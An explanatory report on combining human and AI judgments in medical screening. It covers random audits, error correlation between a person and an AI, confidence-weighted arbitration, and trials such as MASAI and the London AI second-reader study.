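Telling her the AI's overall accuracy would correct this mistake but could cause another. If she hears that it is 88% accurate and starts accepting its suggestions on the passed cases, she will get 120 of them right instead of 150. To rely on the AI appropriately, she needs to know both accuracy rates, 95% on the cases it keeps and 60% on those it passes to her.

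The AI's errors on the cases it keeps may also never come to light on their own. Agarwal and colleagues mention a related difficulty in radiology, the selective labels problem. Whether a patient has further tests depends on whether somebody suspected a disease, so if an AI wrongly clears a patient and nobody else looks at the X-ray, there may be no test to reveal the error. The organization then has no better sample of the AI's work than the person who handles the other cases does.

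### Random audits

The remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the cases the AI has kept. The sample has to be random because cases chosen as odd or worrying would again give a misleading picture. They should judge the sample without seeing the AI's answers, for the same reasons as any second reader. Mixing the sampled cases into their ordinary work would keep them from treating these cases differently.

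Even an audit that finds no errors leaves some uncertainty. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 cases without an error, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

| Random cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
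|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The AI in the example is wrong on 5% of the cases it keeps, so an audit of 300 of them would find about 15 errors. The person could then conclude that its error rate there is probably between 3% and 8%, far below the 40% she sees on the cases it passes on. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that people respond to such figures.

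An audit of 300 cases is far too small for cancer screening. In the example where an AI clears 5,000 mammograms and misses five cancers, its error rate on the cleared cases is one in 1,000. A random sample of 300 would contain no missed cancer about 74% of the time. That result would only put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, which is as high as the cancer rate among all 10,000 women, so it wouldn't show that the AI did better than clearing women at random. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the auditors would need about 3,000 cases without a missed cancer, which would cost $30,000 instead of $3,000 at $10 per reading.

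An audit's accuracy also depends on how the auditors determine the correct answers. A radiologist who rereads a mammogram may miss the same cancer as the AI, so the auditors need later diagnoses as well. The result applies only to the system and the kinds of cases they sampled, so a new version of the AI or a new type of scanner requires a new audit.

Audits also help keep a deferral rule up to date. The rule requires an estimate of how well people would do on the cases the AI keeps, but people stop judging those cases once the AI takes them. The audit sample is then the only source of current figures, and it may show that some cases should go back to people.

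### Dividing the reading in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a milder form of division in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main results for 105,915 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them. The design was therefore partly a split and partly sequential, since the AI allocated the second readings but a radiologist still read every examination.

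The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Tracking these cancers among the women whom the readers cleared is slow, but it can show whether reducing human reading let more cancers through.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
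| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was not much worse, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. It narrowly met this aim, with a rate ratio of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Because radiologists had less reading to do, equal results would still have been a gain.

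The increase in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, was statistically significant. The published rates imply about 340 cancers detected at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 260 and 93 in the other group. Most of the increase therefore comes from about 80 additional cancers found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups probably had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. If so, many of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the women. Sensitivity increased for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which makes it less likely that the additional cancers were mostly harmless.

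Because the AI both allocated the readings and marked the images, the trial can't separate the two effects. Radiologists might have detected the additional cancers because of the marks, because they concentrated on the riskier examinations, or both.

None of the outcomes in Gommers and colleagues' analysis measures trust or reliance. Radiologists could have achieved good results by simply following an accurate AI. A radiologist who is the only reader of an examination may also infer that the AI rated it low-risk, and so read it less carefully. To find out whether either happened, the researchers would have needed radiologists' provisional judgments on at least a random sample of examinations.

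## When do two independent assessments catch more errors than one?

In a redundant arrangement, the person and the AI each answer every case separately. Cross-verification means comparing their answers to find errors in either. The comparison reveals an error only if the answers differ, because a wrong answer that both give looks like a right one. The value of a second assessment therefore depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

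### What agreement and disagreement show about a case

Take the 85% accurate person and the 90% accurate AI again, with two equally common answers and independent errors. Their answers to 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 765 | 85 |
| Person wrong | 135 | 15 |

When the person and the AI agree, their answer is right 98.1% of the time (765 of 780 cases). In the other 220 cases exactly one of them is right, and the AI is right in 135 of these (61.4%). Without the comparison, each of the AI's answers has a 90% chance of being right. The comparison separates most of those answers, which are almost certainly right, from the rest, which are only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

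The disagreements include 85 of the AI's 100 errors and 135 of the person's 150, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A manager who always sides with the AI gets the same answers she would have had without the person's assessment. To gain accuracy, she needs a way to tell the 135 cases where the person is wrong from the 85 where the AI is wrong, such as a further test, an arbitrator or a measure of how confident each assessor was.

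Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. If there are four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the person and the AI would choose the same wrong answer in only 5 of the 15 cases that both get wrong, and an agreed answer would be right 99.4% of the time. In practice, errors may not be spread so evenly, because an option that misleads one assessor may well mislead the other.

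### When the errors overlap

Now suppose that the person and the AI are both wrong on 60 cases instead of 15, while each is as accurate as before. The table shows this case between the two extremes, with the independent case for comparison:

| Cases both get wrong | Error correlation | Cases they agree on | Agreed answers that are right | Disagreements where the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
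| 0 | −0.14 | 750 | 100% | 150 of 250 (60.0%) |
| 15 (independent) | 0 | 780 | 98.1% | 135 of 220 (61.4%) |
| 60 | 0.42 | 870 | 93.1% | 90 of 130 (69.2%) |
| 100 | 0.79 | 950 | 89.5% | 50 of 50 (100%) |

With 60 shared errors, 6.9% of the agreed answers are wrong, but someone who assumes that the errors are independent expects only 1.9% and so trusts agreement too much. She also gets less warning, because the disagreements fall from 220 to 130 and include only 40 of the AI's 100 errors. In the last row, where the person makes every error the AI makes, agreement is no reassurance, because an agreed answer is slightly less likely to be right than the AI's answers are overall.

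Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define error correlation as the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each case, whether the person is wrong and whether the AI is wrong. If h and m are their error rates and ρ is the correlation, then

share both get wrong = h × m + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

For error rates of 15% and 10%, the first term is 1.5% and the square root is about 10.7%. A correlation of 0.42 therefore adds 4.5 points, for a total of 6%. The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the person makes 50 more errors than the AI, so the AI doesn't share at least 50 of her errors.

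Ideally, the two assessors' errors would be negatively correlated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if an AI's prediction errors are negatively correlated with a person's, the person can use strategies guaranteed to improve their results on average. For example, if one forecaster tends to guess a number too high when the other guesses too low, their average will be closer to the truth. With yes-or-no answers, the errors of two good assessors can be only slightly negatively correlated. Even if the person and the AI never make the same error, the correlation is only −0.14.

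### Flagging if either flags, or only if both do

In screening, there are two simple ways to combine a pair of yes-or-no assessments without asking anyone else. The either rule flags a case if at least one assessor flags it, and the both rule flags it only if both do. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, gives the formulas:

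| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − c₁ | Sp₁ × Sp₂ + c₀ |
| Both rule | Se₁ × Se₂ + c₁ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) − c₀ |

Se₁ and Se₂ are the two assessors' sensitivities, and Sp₁ and Sp₂ are their specificities. The terms c₁ and c₀ measure how much their errors overlap beyond chance, c₁ among people with the disease and c₀ among people without it. Both are zero if the errors are independent.

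Suppose two readers each perform like the one in the earlier mammogram example, who found 80 of 100 cancers and recalled 400 healthy women. If their errors are independent, the either rule finds 96 cancers and recalls about 784 healthy women, while the both rule finds 64 cancers and recalls about 16 healthy women. Shared errors reduce the benefit of each rule. When c₁ is positive, the either rule finds fewer extra cases, and when c₀ is positive, the both rule removes fewer false alarms.

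*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules using the chest X-rays of 93,319 patients, taken at hospitals and township health centers in Yichang, China, between 2022 and 2024. Laboratory or tissue tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients. The radiologists' opinions came from the original reports, and the AI analyzed the same images afterwards, so neither could influence the other.

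Jiang and colleagues use diagnostic terms, calling the either rule a "parallel" strategy and the both rule a "serial" one. Both strategies are redundant arrangements. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows what each rule would have found if the errors had been independent.

| | Tuberculosis cases found (of 273) | Patients flagged | Positive predictive value | If errors were independent |
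|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 70 | 679 | 10.3% | |
| AI alone | 229 | 13,515 | 1.7% | |
| Either flags | 229 | 13,556 | 1.7% | 240 found, 1.7% |
| Both flag | 70 | 638 | 11.0% | 59 found, 40% |

Neither rule did much better than one assessor alone. The "either" rule found the same 229 cases as the AI alone and added 41 false alarms. The "both" rule found the same 70 cases as the radiologists alone and removed 41 of their 609 false alarms.

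The reason is that the AI also flagged nearly everything the radiologists flagged. This included all 70 of the tuberculosis cases they found, so they found none of the 44 it missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that, in general, when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed than it is overall. Here the radiologists' sensitivity was 26% overall and zero among the AI's misses. The AI also flagged 568 of the radiologists' 609 false alarms. If the two had made false alarms independently, they would have shared only about 87.

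Part of this probably comes from the thresholds. The AI flagged 14.5% of patients and the radiologists 0.7%. If two assessors find roughly the same images suspicious but one has a much lower threshold, the stricter one's flags will mostly fall within the other's. In that case, adjusting the threshold may be more useful than adding a second opinion. The AI gave 4,618 patients a score above 0.75, and 189 of them had tuberculosis. Flagging only those 4,618 would have found 69% of the cases with a positive predictive value of 4.1%, a compromise that neither combination rule provides.

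The study can't show how good the radiologists were in general, because Jiang and colleagues counted a report as positive only if its conclusion named tuberculosis. A radiologist who described a suspicious shadow without naming the disease would count as having missed it. The positive predictive values are lower bounds, as Jiang and colleagues note, because some flagged patients may have had tuberculosis that nobody tested for. For the same reason, the number of cases that both assessors missed may be higher than 44.

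The Yichang figures also show that the reliability of an agreed answer depends on the answer. Tests confirmed tuberculosis in only 11% of the patients who both assessors said had it, but when both said a patient didn't have it, they were wrong in only about one case in 1,800. The 98.1% in the earlier example applies to both answers only because they were equally common and each assessor was equally accurate on both.

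### Using confidence to choose between two answers

If each assessor also states a confidence level, a rule for combining their answers can sometimes pick the correct one when they disagree. Suppose the 85% accurate person feels sure on half of the cases, where she is right 95% of the time, and unsure on the other half, where she is right 75% of the time. The AI is right on 90% of both halves, and within each half their errors are independent. When the two disagree and she is sure, she is right 68% of the time. When they disagree and she is unsure, the AI is right 75% of the time. Using her answers when she is sure and the AI's when she isn't is 92.5% accurate, better than either alone.

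Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combines answers in this way. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs and scored every category. The participants did not see the networks' answers. The model learned from photographs with known answers how much to rely on each assessor's confidence, then combined the answers to new photographs.

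The accuracy of a pair made up of one person and one network depended on how much information the model received:

| Information combined | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |

Confidence helped most on the hardest images. The networks' confidence added more than people's, probably in part because the networks scored all 16 categories while people gave a single rating. Correcting for the mistakes that people and networks typically made on particular categories raised the figures in the last row further, to 93.3% and 74.8%.

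Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the correlation between assessors' underlying confidence. It was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. (These figures describe confidence, so they aren't directly comparable with the error correlations above.) Because of this lower correlation, pairing a person with a network often gave better results than pairing two people or two networks, even when the added partner was less accurate. In breast screening, this would be an argument for replacing one of two human readers with a slightly less accurate AI.

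The mixed pair did better only when the person and the network were similarly accurate, and a person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always beat two people. Steyvers and colleagues calculate that the gap in accuracy would still have to stay within some limit even if the correlation were zero. The networks are also old and the photographs are of everyday things, so the correlations may be quite different for radiologists and a current AI.

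Other researchers extended the method to language models in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024). The task was to tell an original scientific abstract from an altered version. The researchers measured the model's confidence by how much more predictable one version was to the model than the other. An AI therefore doesn't have to state its confidence in words, which is useful because chatbots' stated confidence can be badly calibrated.

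### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine two assessments may overlook that both rest on the same evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made this error, which researchers call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who adjusts an AI's recommendation for a key test result without realizing that the recommendation already takes it into account.

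The same team develops the idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In their model, the person and the AI each have some pieces of evidence, called cues, about a yes-or-no question. Each set of cues adds up to a score that is positive if the evidence favors "yes" and negative if it favors "no". The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap answers according to the sign of

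her score + weight × the AI's score

A weight of 1 is ideal if all of the AI's cues are new to her. If she already has some of them, a weight of 1 means she counts those twice. Kong and colleagues call the weight "trust", but they infer it from people's answers, so it measures reliance.

In this model, seeing the AI's advice makes the person less accurate than working alone if two conditions hold. First, the overlap must exceed 1 − weight/2, which is 50% for a weight of 1. Second, the AI must be weak enough:

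AI's capability / person's capability < (weight + 2 × overlap − 2) / weight

Capability measures the total evidence each assessor has. It is about 0.91 for an assessor who is right 75% of the time, 2.15 at 85% and 3.28 at 90%. The right-hand side is below 1 unless the overlap is complete, so only an AI that is less accurate than the person can harm her in this way.

The following figures apply the model to a person who is 85% accurate alone, ignores the overlap and receives advice from a 75% accurate AI:

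| Overlap | Accuracy with a weight of 1 | Accuracy with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

When there is little overlap, she benefits even from an AI that is worse than she is, and she does best to give it full weight. The advice harms her at 90% overlap, though giving it less weight limits the damage. Someone who allowed for that overlap perfectly would reach 85.1%, so the advice could add almost nothing.

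Advice from a strong AI improves the person's accuracy, but she may still do worse than the AI would alone. With a weight of 1 and an overlap of 50%, the person who is 85% accurate does worse than the AI once it is more than about 91% accurate. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend withholding the advice of a weak AI that mostly repeats what people know, showing the advice of a moderately good one, and letting a very good one decide alone.

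Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing experiment where online workers answered multiple-choice questions about math, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer, then consulted one of two AI models from 2024 and answered again. In the 2,199 pairs of answers analyzed, the AI had recommended a definite option. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% before the AI's help to 82.4% after it.

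| | Worker with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Workers did significantly worse with GPT-4o than GPT-4o would have done alone, while the difference for Llama could be due to chance. The estimated weight was only 0.285. A simulated rule picked between the worker's answer and GPT-4o's using the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question. It picked GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while workers did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy to 87.7%. The same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers who used Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that these workers had an advantage because they could read Llama's reasoning.

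The low weight doesn't necessarily mean that workers were too distrustful. Kong and colleagues calculated the AI's score from its accuracy on each question over up to 50 attempts, and the workers never saw those attempts. A worker who can't tell whether the AI nearly always gets a question right has good reason to respond less strongly than someone who can.

The data also show no sign of the harmful case. With a weight of 0.285, advice could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, with about 20% for math and almost none for moral reasoning. A second method gave 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, which reverses their order, but both are still far below 86%. The data are inconsistent with workers ignoring the overlap completely, but they can't show how well workers allowed for it. The experiment therefore did not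 confirm the model's prediction that weak AI advice harms people through double counting.

### How two assessments lose their independence

Two assessments most obviously lose their independence when one assessor sees the other's answer. In the earlier example of an AI that adopts the person's answer in half of their disagreements, the chance that an agreed answer is right fell from 98% to 91%. A second checker who sees the first one's results may also search less carefully. Hiding each assessor's results from the other until both have answered prevents this.

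But hiding the results doesn't help if both assessors rely on the same inputs. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that treating two diagnostic tests as independent is reasonable only if they have different biological bases, as a visual examination and a genetic test do. A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray don't meet this standard. If a tumor is invisible on the image, both will miss it.

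Even when the evidence is visible, some cases are harder for everybody. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are misleading. The person is right on 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the misleading ones, while the AI is right on 97.5% and 60%. Their overall accuracy is still 85% and 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
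|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (800) | 741 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Misleading cases (200) | 54 | 44 | 55.1% |
| All cases (1,000) | 795 | 45 | 94.6% |

The two assessors share 45 errors instead of 15, even though neither has influenced the other. When they agree on an easy case, their answer is almost certainly right, but their agreement on a misleading case is almost no evidence that it is. A person who expects 94.6% of agreed answers to be right is well calibrated on average, but if she trusts them all equally, she will trust the ones on misleading cases far too much.

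An AI trained on physicians' decisions can also make the same errors as physicians. Amin and colleagues describe a diagnostic AI that bases its recommendations partly on physicians' past decisions. If those physicians regularly overlooked a form of a disease, the AI may learn to overlook it too. Its agreement with a physician today would then partly reflect the old mistake. Labels based on later outcomes, such as biopsy results, are less likely to pass on these mistakes, although someone has to suspect a disease before ordering a biopsy.

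An AI can become more accurate without becoming more independent of the person it works with. In Kong and colleagues' model, an AI that gains capability by sampling more cues at random from the same pool has the same expected overlap with a person as before. They suggest training AI systems to supply what people miss. Steyvers and colleagues similarly recommend making AI advice as independent of human judgment as possible, for instance by having the AI use a different method. Greater independence may require giving up some accuracy. An AI that makes 120 errors per 1,000 cases, 20 of them shared with the person, leaves fewer errors hidden by agreement than one that makes 100 and shares 60.

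### Measuring error correlation

The direct way to check whether a person and an AI tend to make errors on the same cases is to have both judge a set of cases without seeing each other's answers, then compare their answers with the correct ones. If the share of cases both got wrong is well above the product of their error rates, their errors are positively correlated. In medicine, this calculation is best done separately for people with and without the disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* measures the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no results.

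In the Yichang data, the correlation between the two assessors' errors is about 0.26 for patients with confirmed tuberculosis and 0.18 for the rest. The first figure is the highest possible given how many cases each assessor missed, and the second is close to its maximum of 0.20. When one assessor makes far more errors than the other, the correlation can be low even though their errors overlap almost completely. Reporting the counts as well is therefore safer. Here, the radiologists missed all 44 of the cases the AI missed.

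If the correct answers for the current cases are unknown but both error rates are known from earlier tests, the disagreement rate is enough for an estimate:

share both get wrong = (person's error rate + AI's error rate − disagreement rate) / 2

In the running example, with two possible answers and 13% disagreement, both assessments are wrong in (15% + 10% − 13%) / 2 = 6% of cases. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* uses similar reasoning to infer that two diagnostic tests are positively dependent if they agree more often than their known accuracy implies. Estimating shared errors this way requires accurate error rates. If the AI's error rate on the current cases has dropped to 8%, the correct estimate is 5%, not the 6% an analyst would get by still assuming 10%.

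Organizations that check only disagreements will never measure how many errors the person and the AI share, because in a two-option task all shared errors are among the cases where they agree. They also need to find the correct answers for a random sample of agreed cases. In a sample of 300, the 85% accurate person and the 90% accurate AI would share about 6 errors if their errors were independent, and about 21 if they shared 60 errors per 1,000 cases overall. A sample of that size would usually be enough to distinguish the two situations, but it would probably contain no errors for a disease as rare as tuberculosis in Yichang, where about one agreed negative in 1,800 was a known miss.

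## How are conflicting assessments resolved, and what does trust do to the outcome?

When a person and an AI disagree, someone has to decide whose answer to use. The 85% accurate person and the 90% accurate AI, whose errors are independent, would disagree in 220 of 1,000 cases. Settling all 220 correctly would give 985 right answers, and settling them all wrongly would give 765.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

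When a person and an AI disagree, an organization can let the person decide every time. It can instead follow whichever party is more reliable on average, or whichever has better reason to be confident about the case at hand. It can also ask a third reader or have a group discuss the case.

| Who settles the 220 disagreements | Settled correctly | Right answers in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 85 | 850 |
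| The AI, as the more reliable party | 135 | 900 |
| The person when she is sure, otherwise the AI | 160 | 925 |
| A third reader who is right on 85% of them | 187 | 952 |
| A third reader who is right on 60% of them | 132 | 897 |

The third row uses the earlier example where the person is right on 95% of the cases she feels sure about and 75% of the rest.

A third reader improves on the AI only by settling more than 61.4% of the disagreements correctly. People and AI systems tend to disagree on difficult cases, so a reader who is right on 85% of all cases may be right on a much smaller share of these. The same is true of a discussion group. Its members may expose a mistake by explaining what they saw, but a confident member can also talk the others out of the right answer.

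An AI can arbitrate too. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested this on mammograms that radiologists had already recalled after double reading and arbitration. Dismissing the areas with the lowest AI scores would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, but would also have dismissed 17 of the 295 cancers the readers had found.

### Weighing answers by confidence

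Log-odds give a simple way to weigh one answer against another. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Chance of being right | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Each assessor's log-odds count toward the answer they chose, and the answer with the higher total wins. If only average accuracy is known, the AI's log-odds of 2.20 outweigh the person's 1.73. The difference of 0.46 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1, so the AI is right in 61.4% of their disagreements.

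Now suppose the person is 95% confident in a particular case and is right in 95% of such cases. Her log-odds of 2.94 outweigh the AI's 2.20, and she is right in 68% of these disagreements. The AI's confidence can also vary, and if it were well calibrated and 98% confident in this case, its log-odds of 3.89 would outweigh hers.

The rule also works with a third reader. If a second person who is 85% accurate sides with the first against the AI, their combined log-odds of 3.47 outweigh the AI's, and they are right in 78% of such cases. But adding their log-odds assumes their errors are independent. If both are wrong on 9% of cases, instead of the 2.25% expected with independent errors, the AI is right slightly more than half the time when both oppose it. This matters for arbitration because people may share more errors with each other than with an AI, as the confidence correlations in Steyvers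 and colleagues' experiment suggest.

When a disease is rare, the calculation must include its prevalence. Suppose an AI and a reader each find 80 of 100 cancers among 10,000 women and flag 400 healthy women, with independent errors. A woman's log-odds of having cancer start at −4.60. If the AI flags her and the reader clears her, the flag adds 2.99 and the clearance subtracts 1.57, which leaves −3.18, or a 4% chance of cancer. An arbitrator should therefore expect about 96% of the AI flags that the reader cleared to be false alarms.

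Misplaced trust changes this estimate considerably. An arbitrator who gives the AI's flag half the weight it deserves would put the woman's chance of cancer at 0.9%, slightly below the average for all the women. One who gives it twice the weight it deserves would put it at 45%.

### When confidence is miscalibrated

A confidence-weighted rule gives the most influence to whoever claims the most certainty. If a person says she is 95% sure but is right in only 80% of such cases, the rule still selects her answer over the AI's when they disagree, even though she would be right in only 31% of those disagreements.

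Relying on stated confidence can also do worse than ignoring it. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases and a person is right on 85%, whether or not she feels sure. If she feels sure on half of the cases, following her on those and the AI on the rest would be right on 87.5% of cases, compared with 90% for always following the AI. Claims of very high confidence are especially harmful. Someone who says she is 99% sure gets a log-odds score of 4.60, enough to outvote the AI and another 85% accurate person together.

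The remedy is to use measured accuracy instead of stated confidence. If she has been right in 80% of past cases where she said 95%, the rule should use 80%. This works if she is consistently overconfident but still more confident when she is more likely to be right. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, the rule replaces every confidence level with her overall accuracy of 85% and always follows the AI.

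### Arbitration with an AI as the second reader

Arbitrators in breast screening often have to weigh an AI's opinion without a confidence score. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied how arbitrators used the opinion of an AI that drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores.

Warren and colleagues used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS screening centers in London. They excluded some women, mainly because the AI could not process their examinations, which left 45,602. They then compared two arrangements for the same women. The human arm used the decisions of the original first and second readers, while the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's.

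Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each center's rules. One center arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall. The arbitrators looked at the images before they saw the earlier opinions and the AI's boxes. Their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

The AI arm had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% in the human arm. Sensitivity was low in both because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody had noticed at screening. The AI arm met the study's test of noninferiority, which allowed it to be up to five percentage points worse. This margin is generous for specificity, because a five-point drop would more than double the number of recalls, but the actual differences between the arms were much smaller.

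Replacing the second reader with AI halved ordinary readings, or cut them by 46% after allowing for examinations the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the other, which was already arbitrating many more cases. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On the same assumption, their published counts imply a saving of about 34%.

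Arbitration also removed most of the AI's additional cancer detections. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages:

| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled after arbitration | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
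| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women with interval cancers. After arbitration, 8.8% were still marked for recall, compared with 5.9% in the human arm. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with the AI did not lead to earlier detection.

Google made the AI and trained the arbitrators to use it, and several of the researchers work at the company. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public body, funded the study. The noninferiority result favors Google's product, although the study also found a loss of early detections.

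### Did the arbitrators distrust a correct AI?

The drop from 32.4% to 8.8% could mean that arbitrators rejected good advice because they didn't trust its source. To investigate, Warren and colleagues examined the 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged but the arbitrators had cleared. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of them.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
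| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In 36 of the 84 cases, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who found no cancer in the marked area was right about that area. Some of these flags were probably luck, because the AI also marked something on 7% of healthy women's mammograms. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers by chance.

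A smaller study, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, found the same problem with another AI. The AI gave intermediate or elevated scores to 10 of 18 mammograms from women with interval cancers but marked the actual cancer in only three.

For the other 48 women, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. Half of them also had marks in other places or a second cancer that the AI had missed. The AI made 1.27 false marks per case across all 93 women, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. These extra marks may have made the correct ones less convincing.

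Arbitrators could also compare the images with those from the previous screening, which the AI did not analyze. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. An area that has not changed in three years looks less suspicious, although a slow-growing cancer may also show little change in that time.

Arbitrators overruled the AI far less often when the original screening had found the cancer. The published figures imply that the AI flagged about 332 women with such cancers, and arbitrators overruled it on 13 of them, or 4%. It also flagged about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers, and arbitrators overruled it on 80, or 76%. For healthy women, they overruled 2,307 of 3,124 flags, or 74%.

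The arbitrators accepted nearly all of the AI's flags on cancers that earlier readers had also recognized. For the later cancers, they were no more likely to accept a flag than they were for a healthy woman. General distrust of the AI doesn't explain this pattern well, given how many flags they accepted in the first group. A simpler explanation is that they accepted flags when they could see something suspicious themselves.

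Sometimes the arbitrators may have had no visible abnormality to find. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found no visible abnormality in 82 (69%). If an AI can detect some of these cancers, arbitrators who rely on what they can see will tend to dismiss the cases where the AI adds the most.

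Accepting all the flags would have meant recalling about 25 more healthy women for every additional woman with cancer. Only 4% of the flags the arbitrators overruled were on women with cancer, whereas 20% of the women they recalled in the AI arm had it.

In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all. Arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. One can't tell from these answers whether low trust led arbitrators to reject a mark or an unconvincing mark lowered their trust. Varying whether arbitrators know a mark came from the AI would help separate these explanations. Sossavi and colleagues studied how this knowledge affects second readers.

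### Recalls after AI flags in a Swedish trial

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden provides evidence from routine screening. Two radiologists and an AI made by the company Lunit read each mammogram independently. If any of them flagged it, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a paper in the journal *Radiology*, report what happened to the flagged cases among 54,991 women:

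| Flagged by | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
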